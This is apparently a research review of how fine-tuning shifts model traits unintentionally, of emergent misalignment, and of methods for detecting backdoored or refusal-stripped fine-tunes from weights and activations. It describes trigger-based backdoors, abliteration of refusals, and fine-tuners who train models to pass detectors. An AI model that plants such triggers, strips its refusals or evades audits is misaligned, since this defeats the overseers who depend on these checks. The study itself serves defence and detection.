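Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, chose 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy, caring about animals and claiming to be sentient. They tried to strengthen each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
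- reinforcement learning, with a grading model's score for the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The team did not use every method on every model, which left 240 runs. After each run, they scored the model on all 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions per trait. They discarded the 24 runs that did not strengthen the trait they targeted.

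The side effect of training for trait $A$ on trait $B$ is

$$S(A\to B) = \frac{\bar z_B(\text{after}) - \bar z_B(\text{before})}{\sigma_B},$$

where $\bar z_B$ is the average score for $B$ on a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of those scores. A side effect of 1 is therefore a shift of one standard deviation.

The average side effect was about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait. Summed over the 23 other traits, side effects came to roughly six times the intended change, although noise inflates this total because rises and falls both add to it. Runs that changed the intended trait more also tended to have larger side effects.

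Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of forecasting the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the results, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training for other traits | 0.58 |
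| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best set of predictions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of $B$ on $A$ | 0.18 |

The best forecast came from running the same experiment on other models, but even this accounts for only about half of the variation in rank. It could help a developer who can try a dataset on a cheaper model first, but it doesn't explain the side effects.

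The system prompt's success is more informative because a system prompt changes no weights. Some of fine-tuning's effects on other traits must therefore resemble what the model already does when asked to play a role, which favours the inference account. Example answers in the prompt predicted the shifts well for the pretrained Qwen model (0.67) but poorly for the chat version (0.16).

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the test questions and the grading rules but not the results. In some conditions the researchers told it to assume a theory, for example that traits are directions in activation space and affect each other in proportion to their alignment. No theory clearly improved Claude's predictions compared with using its own judgement. Since Claude saw no weights or activations, this tests Claude's forecasting, not the geometry.

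Models may be able to learn to predict their own changes. In *Training model to predict its own generalization*, Qiu trained Qwen models to predict how fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject would change their advice on another. A 4-billion-parameter model beat the simpler baselines, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model did not. The method has not been tested on surprising cases because Qiu could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

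### Drift, and benign traits that raise harmful ones

The method in the third row of the table predicts the effect on trait $B$ from the average effect of training for all the other traits, so it ignores which trait the training was for. It still did as well as the system prompt, so much of a fine-tune's side effect is the same whatever the fine-tune is meant to teach.

Hunter and colleagues call this common component "drift". In Qwen3.5-9B it raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the pretrained model and the chat model, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning seems to undo part of the chat training. The team measured behaviour, so the result does not show that the weights also move back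 towards the pretrained ones.

Some of the drift may come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote most of the example answers. In an earlier experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved strongly towards Qwen3-8B's when Qwen had written the answers, but they moved towards Nemotron's no more than chance would predict when Nemotron had written them. Engels and Nanda describe a similar case, in which Gemini picked up its confusion from the model that wrote its training answers.

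Training for several harmless traits raised harmful ones in all three models. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on average and punitiveness by 0.62. Training for risk-seeking raised compliance by 0.65, rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Training models to claim sentience had the largest effect, raising self-preservation by 1.10.

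These numbers are a good reason to repeat safety tests after any fine-tune, but they are weaker evidence that cooperation itself is dangerous. The average fine-tune of Qwen3.5-9B raised compliance by 0.56, so a good part of the 0.84 rise from the cooperation fine-tune may be drift. Subtracting each model's drift first would show which pairs of traits are really linked.

Reinforcement learning produced a different pattern of side effects for the same traits. The best predictor of these side effects was again how the same method affected other models, at 0.63. If the model only adopted the character that a trait implies, the choice of method should matter less. However, the two methods also train on different text, because reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers.

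### Why the side effects are not symmetric

The last row of the table seems to conflict with the first-order account. In that account, a gradient step on one example changes the log-probability of another by an inner product that is the same in both directions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, rely on this symmetry to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But under supervised fine-tuning, the effect of $B$ on $A$ hardly predicted the effect of $A$ on $B$. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Under reinforcement learning, the correlation between the effects in the two directions was 0.56.

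The difference between the methods suggests an explanation. Let $m_A$ be the model's score for trait $A$ and $L_A$ the loss on the example answers for it. To first order,

$$S(A\to B) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla m_B, \qquad S(B\to A) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_B\cdot\nabla m_A.$$

These are equal if lowering each loss moves the weights in the same way as raising the corresponding score. That is roughly what reinforcement learning does, because its reward is the score. Supervised fine-tuning imitates 50 written answers, which also have a style, a length and an author. Suppose that these features add the same extra push $d$ to every fine-tune, so that $-\nabla L_A = \nabla m_A + d$. Then

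$$S(A\to B) - S(B\to A) \approx \eta\, d\cdot(\nabla m_B - \nabla m_A),$$

which is the difference between the drift in $B$ and the drift in $A$. With the drift measured in Qwen3.5-9B, two traits with no real connection could look strongly asymmetric. Training for claims of sentience would lower care for the user by 0.99, and training for care would raise claims of sentience by 0.72.

Other explanations fit less well. Each run used a single random seed, but noise alone cannot explain the result, because the same supervised side effects correlated at 0.71 across models. The scoring scale may contribute, since a trait that already scores near 0 or 100 can move in only one direction, though Hunter and colleagues excluded the clearest such cases.

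Long training can also break the symmetry. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a fuller first-order formula by Ren and Sutherland, which multiplies the tangent kernel by the error on the training example and by a term for the model's current probabilities on the tested prompt. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that the kernel of a handwritten-digit classifier stayed fairly stable during training while the error changed. If the errors on $A$ vanish sooner than those on $B$, the total effects can differ even though the kernel is symmetric. But the supervised runs on the Qwen models took only seven steps (one pass over 50 examples in batches of eight), whereas reinforcement learning took up to 15 and was more symmetric.

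The value of 0.18 is a good reason not to use symmetry as a shortcut, but only weak evidence against the first-order account. A fairer test would measure the same quantity that training changes. Researchers could fine-tune on the answers for $A$, record the change in the log-probability of the answers for $B$, and then do the reverse. If the first-order account is right, the two changes should be equal for a short enough run.

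Transfer between abilities is also asymmetric. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on each of four benchmarks in 11 languages and tested them on all the others. Training on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, helped other tasks most, but TruthfulQA was also the task most easily harmed by training on others. What a model was tested on explained more of the variation than what it was trained on. Drift follows the same pattern, as does Nadaf's finding that the first training step mainly predicts which prompts are easily affected.

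### Training loss and learning schedules

A simpler predictor is how well the model has learned its training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on insecure code and several kinds of advice. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the logarithm of the training loss fell.

They then asked whether a different route through weight space could reach an equally low loss with less misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it. For every pair of runs, they checked whether the one with the lower loss was also better aligned, and by how much. The largest advantage was about 17 points out of 100 on the usual 24 test questions. It shrank to about 4 points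 on 200 everyday questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful subjects, so most of the original gap was probably noise.

A narrow solution could still exist despite this result. In the three-weight model described earlier, every gradient step on the training example lies along one line, so no schedule could reach the solution that leaves the other output unchanged, but a different loss could. The experiment also covered only one model and one dataset, and the schedules gave similar training curves. Loss correlated more strongly with the alignment score on the questions about harmful subjects (0.84) than on the everyday questions (0.51), where it explained only about a quarter of the variance between runs.

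Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment appears late in training. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested checkpoints saved during training. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Misalignment could still depend steadily on loss, because a skill score can level off while the loss keeps falling. The late start also depends partly on the test, because the researchers dated misalignment from the point where the difference from a model trained on secure code became statistically significant. A larger test would probably detect it sooner.

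Sometimes a broad shift can't be predicted from the training loss. In one experiment in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, GPT-4.1 had to extend a pattern to US presidents missing from its training data. Runs with some random seeds succeeded, while others failed. In the successful runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass over the data, with no matching change in the training loss.

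### Predictions from inside the model

If behaviour follows geometry, fine-tuning for opposite traits should shift a model's activations in opposing directions. Hunter and colleagues checked this on an earlier version of their data, with 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base. All 276 cosines between the shifts were positive, mainly because a common component made up about half of each shift. After they removed that component, the shifts for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. However, they measured the shifts on neutral prompts, where many of the traits may barely show.

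Overlap between the components that matter for two tasks has done better at predicting lost abilities. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified these components for each task in 24 pairs. In all three models tested, the more the components overlapped, the more fine-tuning on one task tended to damage performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered some of the lost performance, so the overlap seems to be one cause of the damage.

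Zhang and colleagues tried to predict misalignment from the activations a model had before narrow fine-tuning. They measured the strength of these activations along 150 random directions for each test prompt, then fitted a linear model to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answer to that prompt would be. The linear model explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variance between prompts. For everyday questions after training on financial advice, the typical error fell from about 26 points to 20.

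This forecast uses no information about the training data, so it can predict which prompts are vulnerable but not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment. Askin and colleagues had a language model judge, from the prompt alone, how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer. Prompts that left more room had higher rates of misalignment after fine-tuning. For example, a question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Activations could predict misalignment simply because they encode this difference.

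The pretrained model's scores were less useful for prediction. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the pretrained and misaligned models' harmlessness on each question. The correlation should be much higher if emergent misalignment were simply a return to the pretrained model, although pretrained models are hard to compare because they follow instructions poorly.

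How well a model knows a task may also help to predict how far misalignment spreads from it. Askin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial tasks where each prompt had one answer labelled aligned and another labelled misaligned. They found that misalignment spread less from tasks the model had learned poorly, partly because those tasks were harder to misalign. The relation was weaker, but still present, when they measured the spread relative to the misalignment in the training domain.

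Pre-training mattered mostly for the hard tasks. When the share of misaligned answers in the pre-training data rose from 32.5% to 100%, transfer increased from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. This comparison covers only six tasks, and nobody has repeated it in a large model.

### What a misalignment rate measures

Forecasts of broad shifts are limited by how reliably researchers can measure those shifts. Emergent misalignment varies more across models and random seeds than the early demonstrations suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of their 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with only one. They concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues used 13 datasets instead of relying mainly on insecure code.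 They found no clear relation between size and susceptibility among eight open models, and the most susceptible had 14 billion parameters.

Superficial features of the data can also mislead. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

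Rao and colleagues also looked for a geometric warning sign. Earlier work had reported that a rank-1 adapter turns sharply in weight space around the time misalignment appears. They saw one such turn, near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases. Their results come from one model and mainly one dataset. The length artefact affects the evidence on how easily misalignment reverses, but does not call the original effect into question.

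Studies also need to control for the subject of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers from a chemistry forum, training on the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on those with the fewest. For 12 of the 13 harmful datasets in their benchmark, EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment.

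EMERGE scores eight behaviours instead of one: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. If a behaviour's rate goes from $r$ to $r'$, its score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the remaining room that fine-tuning used up. This makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. A rise from 70% to 85% scores 0.5, while a rise from 2% to 17% scores 0.15. Deception, which rose in all eight models, started at 46% to 70%, so its large scores need reading with this in mind.

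The usual misalignment rate, measured with the eight questions of Betley and colleagues, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of the eight behaviour scores over 104 fine-tunes. It was much less useful for predicting which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero when averaged over the models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. Each fine-tune used a single seed, so some of these differences may not recur.

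Fine-tuned models that behave differently may still share a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their importance to misalignment in several fine-tunes. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were at the same locations in every fine-tune, and activations at those locations in one model could partly replace those in another. If similar mechanisms can produce deception in one fine-tune and discrimination in another, we could predict from the shared part that a model will misbehave, but not how.

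## Detecting harmful fine-tunes from their weights

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model has its weights and can often get the starting model's weights too, but seldom has the training data. The difference between the two sets of weights contains everything the fine-tuning changed. Behavioural tests show only how the model answers the prompts the tester thought of. They are especially poor at finding backdoors, which are behaviours trained to appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The weights that produce these behaviours are in the file even if no one types the trigger.

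Detecting a harmful fine-tune from its weights can mean finding a backdoor's trigger, identifying the fine-tune's topic or recognising that the model's general behaviour has changed. These are separate problems, and a method that solves one may fail at the others. Most work on reading weights concerns backdoors, but emergent misalignment is a change in general behaviour.

### Watching the leading directions

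WeightWatch, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, assumes that the largest directions in the weight difference correspond to newly learned behaviour. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, take the weight differences of the two matrices that write into the activations passed between layers.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the 20 leading output directions of each difference, which makes 40 per layer.
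3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any later input whose cosine falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the ranges cover more inputs. If $n$ inputs all come from the same source, the latest one sets a new high or low on a given direction with probability $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets new highs or lows on many directions at once.

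Zhong and Ragunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of backdoor that switch off a model's refusals. For eight of them, it flagged 93–100% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with false-positive rates below 1%. It flagged only 67% for the ninth, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in ordinary conversations. On five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, a method that only queries the model, flagged at most 32% at a false-positive rate of 2%.

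These rates are per input rather than per model. WeightWatch can stop an attack when someone uses the trigger, but it doesn't show in advance whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. For auditing, Zhong and Raghunathan ran three popular chat models on a million transcripts and examined the transcripts with the most extreme cosines. Qwen 2.5 7B had many more directions related to emoji than the other two. In a follow-up test, it used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo 7B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Such an audit can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the transcripts, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in them.

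### Training a model to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed diff interpretation tuning, which trains an adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe its own weight change. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes of one starting model. Each brought a particular topic, such as basketball, into its answers whenever the prompt opened with a certain three-digit code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes so that each model, with the adapter added, would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on the remaining 100.

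A language model graded each answer on a five-point scale by how well it matched the true topic. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the triggers were invisible characters that had not appeared in its training.

The adapter could not find the triggers, however. Goel and colleagues retrained it to report the code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 right in any of five models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that producing a hidden behaviour is easier for a model than working backwards to the input that triggers it. Similarly, reading a program that checks a scrambled password may reveal its possible outputs but not the password.

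The adapter also has to be trained for the right kind of change. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on fine-tunes that had learned a news story, while an adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22. An inspector would need to know which kind of change to look for and make thousands of examples of it. All the fine-tunes in the main test had a hidden topic, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate. That rate matters because an adapter that names a topic for every model would be of little use for screening.

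### Recovering a trigger from the vocabulary

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered trigger words without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning has trained a model to respond to a particular word, it should have changed the early matrices that process the word in a way that affects that word unusually strongly.

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Let $x_l[k]$ be the activations that token $k$ typically feeds into layer $l$, measured on the trusted starting model. Let $\Delta W_l$ be the difference between a suspect matrix and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune. Khilar computes

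$$\sigma_l(k) = \|\Delta W_l\,x_l[k]\|$$

for every token and averages it over the layer's input matrices. This number alone is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a model affect much the same tokens strongly. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ of its scores among clean fine-tunes:

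$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

If a token scores 5.0 and clean models average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its $z$ is only 0.4. A token that scores 2.0 when clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a $z$ of 10, although its raw score is lower. Among tokens made of at least three letters, the method reports the one with the highest $z$ in the early layers.

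Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with the user's wrong answer. A detection rule fixed before the test picked out a token from the trigger phrase in all 14 backdoored models, which were built on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

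The same scores can be used to detect whether a model has a backdoor. The first version of this test also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms, but zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a true rate as high as 39%.

These results cover one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters. Khilar also found that restoring all the examined weights to their starting values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The method therefore detects a trace of the training, not the mechanism behind the backdoor.

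Khilar's success is hard to compare with Goel and colleagues' failure, because Khilar's rule ignores tokens made of digits. It could not have found the numeric codes that Goel and colleagues' adapter missed.

### Language models as inspectors

A general-purpose language model can also judge a weight change if someone first puts it into readable form. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, wrote a script that condenses the weight change into a one-page summary of the tokens it affects most. GPT-6 Astra read the page with a short description of what the fine-tune was meant to do, and judged whether the fine-tune did anything else relevant to security. The backdoor in the main experiment made generated code send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A typical page for a model with this backdoor had a row showing that the fine-tune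 raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test".

Among fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the replacement. When Bulut deleted those rows, Astra flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows. When the new address was described in the brief as intended, it flagged only one.

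Much of the method's success comes from the summary page. A simple script that read the same page also caught 40 backdoored models, though it raised 26 false alarms on the clean ones. The method worked best on the kind of backdoor Bulut had designed the page for. Astra caught 14 of 16 redirects to a different new address, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character.

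It also detected none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Half of the page was empty because it describes a component that these adapters did not change. A summary designed for adapters might do better, but most of the fine-tunes discussed in earlier sections used LoRA.

Detecting a harmful fine-tune by reading the raw weights is harder. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models as plain text. They told it that one model was poisoned and did not let it run any code. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been mixed in throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it came from later fine-tuning. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

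Goworek and colleagues think the difference comes from how far each poisoned model was from the clean one. They had trained the first poisoned model separately from the start, so it differed from the clean one in many ways. They made the second by training the clean model a little further, which slightly changed all its weights. Someone inspecting a downloaded fine-tune faces this second, harder case.

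Both tests were also easier than real inspection, because Astra only had to choose which of two models was poisoned. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a language model that could run its own analysis code picked the backdoored fine-tune in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of 17. In Goworek and colleagues' experiments, Astra never identified the trigger or described what the poisoned model did.

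Some researchers instead train a model to read weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and toy networks of only about 2,000 weights each. Bulut reports that the best setting detected 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

### Classifiers with perfect scores

Classifiers trained on labelled examples have much better reported results. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of benign and poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using simple measures of the size of the weight change.

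A classifier this accurate may be detecting differences in training settings rather than harmful fine-tuning. An update's size also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so size could separate two groups that differ only in those settings. Khilar reports false alarms on clean models trained with a low learning rate, which shows that this is a real problem. Detectors can also become less accurate as models get larger. Khilar cites a weight-based detector that separated harmful from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

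### Recognising a change of disposition

The most developed method for recognising a broader change is TRACE, by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. It compares an unknown weight difference with reference differences from known training data:

1. Fine-tune the starting model repeatedly on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary tasks.
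2. Average the weight differences from the compliant data to get $\mu_C$. Average those from the refusals and from the ordinary tasks separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages, $\mu_N$.
3. Find the non-negative numbers $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_N$ that bring $\gamma_C\mu_C + \gamma_N\mu_N$ as close as possible to the unknown difference.
4. Compute the score $s_H = \gamma_C/(\gamma_C+\gamma_N)$.

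If the best fit has $\gamma_C = 0.6$ and $\gamma_N = 0.2$, for example, the score is 0.75.

In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score correlated almost perfectly with the share of harmful examples in the training data. In the most informative control, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, and varied only whether the answers complied with harmful requests or refused them. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful model scores higher than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. TRACE reached 0.988 on these pairs, while the length of the update alone reached 0.744. A classifier based on WeightWatch's leading directions reached 0.566, so directions that are useful for monitoring inputs may be poor at classifying models.

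Models with higher TRACE scores were also more vulnerable to attacks designed to get round their refusals, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93.

References made with LoRA also ranked fully fine-tuned models well, even though the two methods moved the weights in very different directions. In three of the four models, the direction from harmless to harmful fine-tunes under LoRA had a cosine of 0.003 to 0.006 with the corresponding direction under full fine-tuning. TRACE compares about 670 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B, and random directions in a space that size would typically have a cosine of 0.00004. A small overlap therefore seems to be enough to rank models. Choosing a threshold is harder, because the training settings shift the scores and a high AUROC does not guarantee a low false-positive rate at a threshold fixed in advance.

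However, TRACE measures compliance with harmful requests, which is different from emergent misalignment. Bao and colleagues did not test models trained on insecure code or bad advice. TRACE also depends heavily on its reference set. It scored 0.232 on backdoored models, which means it tended to rank them as less harmful than clean ones. Adding backdoored models to the reference set raised the score to 0.721.

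Researchers could build references for emergent misalignment in the same way. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark would be a natural starting point, since most of its datasets have matched harmless controls. But a single average might represent misaligned models badly, because they can misbehave in such different ways.

There is little direct evidence on whether broad dispositions can be detected from weights. Springer and colleagues' overlap score was informative only for fine-tunes of all the weights. In another test by Goworek and colleagues, Astra identified which of two adapters had a malicious persona in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only 1% of the time. But the cases used just two malicious and two harmless adapters, and Astra relied partly on which layers had changed most, so it may have used a difference unrelated to the personas. Bulut also describes an experiment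 in which a frontier model had four attempts to identify from the weights which of two fine-tunes was sycophantic, but could not. None of these tests measured how often a method would mistake a harmless fine-tune for an emergently misaligned one.

Emergent misalignment may be hard to recognise from the weights because, as Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest, very little of the weight change lies along a persona direction. A summary of the largest changes could easily leave out the part that does.

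### A test on public models

Most of these studies used models that the researchers had made themselves. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, instead tested models that people had uploaded for others to use. Abliteration removes refusals by editing the weights to erase the activation direction that refusal depends on. Such an edit is simple in geometric terms, so Hurtado measured what share of each matrix's change lay along its single leading direction,

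$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the change. The share is 1 for a rank-1 edit and small for a change spread over many directions.

Hurtado compared 57 models without refusals with 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. The weight measure separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. A measure of how differently the model's activations responded to harmful and harmless prompts reached 0.84, and the two measures combined reached 0.95. The weight measure responds to any low-rank edit, including one that strengthens refusals, so the activation measure is needed to tell whether the edit weakened or strengthened them. On model families not used to set the threshold, the combined test caught 90% of the models without refusals but also flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

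### Running the model instead

For emergent misalignment, activations currently provide better evidence than weights. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports tracking seven activation directions related to alignment while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used to set up the monitors, the false-negative rate was 1.8% and the false-positive rate was 2.0%. Successive checkpoints from one training run tend to be similar, so this is weaker evidence than results from 468 separate models would be. On a fourth dataset, harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations a long way, but the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning.

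Activations can also reveal a fine-tune's topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a language-model agent identified the topics of narrow fine-tunes from the differences between the fine-tuned models' activations and the starting model's.

Running the model helped even with Bulut's backdoors. He ran the starting model and the fine-tune on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the fine-tune had made at least twice as likely. With this list instead of the weight summary, Astra caught 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA adapters, and flagged 1 of 160 clean models. None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still had a slight effect on them. It made the wrong address more likely, usually without changing the code the model wrote, so a tester who read only the code would probably have missed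 the backdoor.

Behavioural testing works best when a change is broad. If a model gives misaligned answers to 5% of ordinary questions, the chance that 100 independent answers include no misaligned ones is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is 61%, so a tester would need many more answers. Wang and colleagues warn that sampling answers may not detect every form of misalignment, and suggest that activation features chosen to detect one form may help detect others.

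Behavioural tests can also miss harmful fine-tunes, even with more information. Bulut cites an auditing agent that could query both models and read the training data. With its threshold set to give 1% false positives, it caught harmful fine-tunes in only 56.2% of its audits.

### Fine-tuners who know the test

Someone who knows how a test works may be able to train a harmful model that passes it. Khilar and Hurtado each showed this for their own method, and in both cases the model kept its harmful behaviour and most or all of its other abilities. Bulut did not test the method against such an attacker. The detection rates above therefore apply to models whose makers were not trying to avoid detection, and a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is harmless if its maker may have been trying to pass the test.

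Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so, as Khilar notes, they do not cover backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data.

Every comparison with a starting model also requires a trustworthy copy of that model. An inspector should get it from the original publisher, not from the person who uploaded the fine-tune.

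### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful models are rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models, 100 of them harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful models and 999 harmless ones, so only 8.3% of the flagged models are harmful.

The table shows the same calculation for some of the measured rates, assuming all 100 harmful models are of the kind each test was designed to catch.

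| Test | Harmful models caught | Harmless models flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged models that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| Nghiem and colleagues, activations | 98.2% | 2.0% | about 2,100 | 4.7% |
| Bulut, weight summary | 85% | 2.2% | about 2,300 | 3.7% |
| Hurtado, weights and activations | 90% | 11% | about 11,100 | 0.8% |

If about one in 1,000 models is harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of the models it flags to be harmful. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Bulut's test on 320 clean models shows only that the rate is probably below 4.1%.

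If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, running it on the 1,089 flagged models leaves 81 harmful ones and about 10 harmless ones. Two tests of the weights may well make the same mistakes, for example on a harmless model trained with an unusual learning rate, so it is better if the second test runs the model and checks its outputs.

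## Keeping a fine-tune narrow, and repairing one that is not

Unlike an inspector, a developer controls both the training data and the training procedure. Most defences against spillover change one of these, and the first-order account gives a rough prediction for each. Testing the defences is harder than it looks, because several reduce misalignment to almost zero on the usual questions but leave it in place on prompts that resemble the training data.

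### Mixing in good examples

Mixing ordinary examples into a narrow dataset should work the same way as adding $x_2$ to the three-weight model's training data. Each ordinary example adds a loss term that holds some outputs in place, which should also keep the outputs on similar prompts steady.

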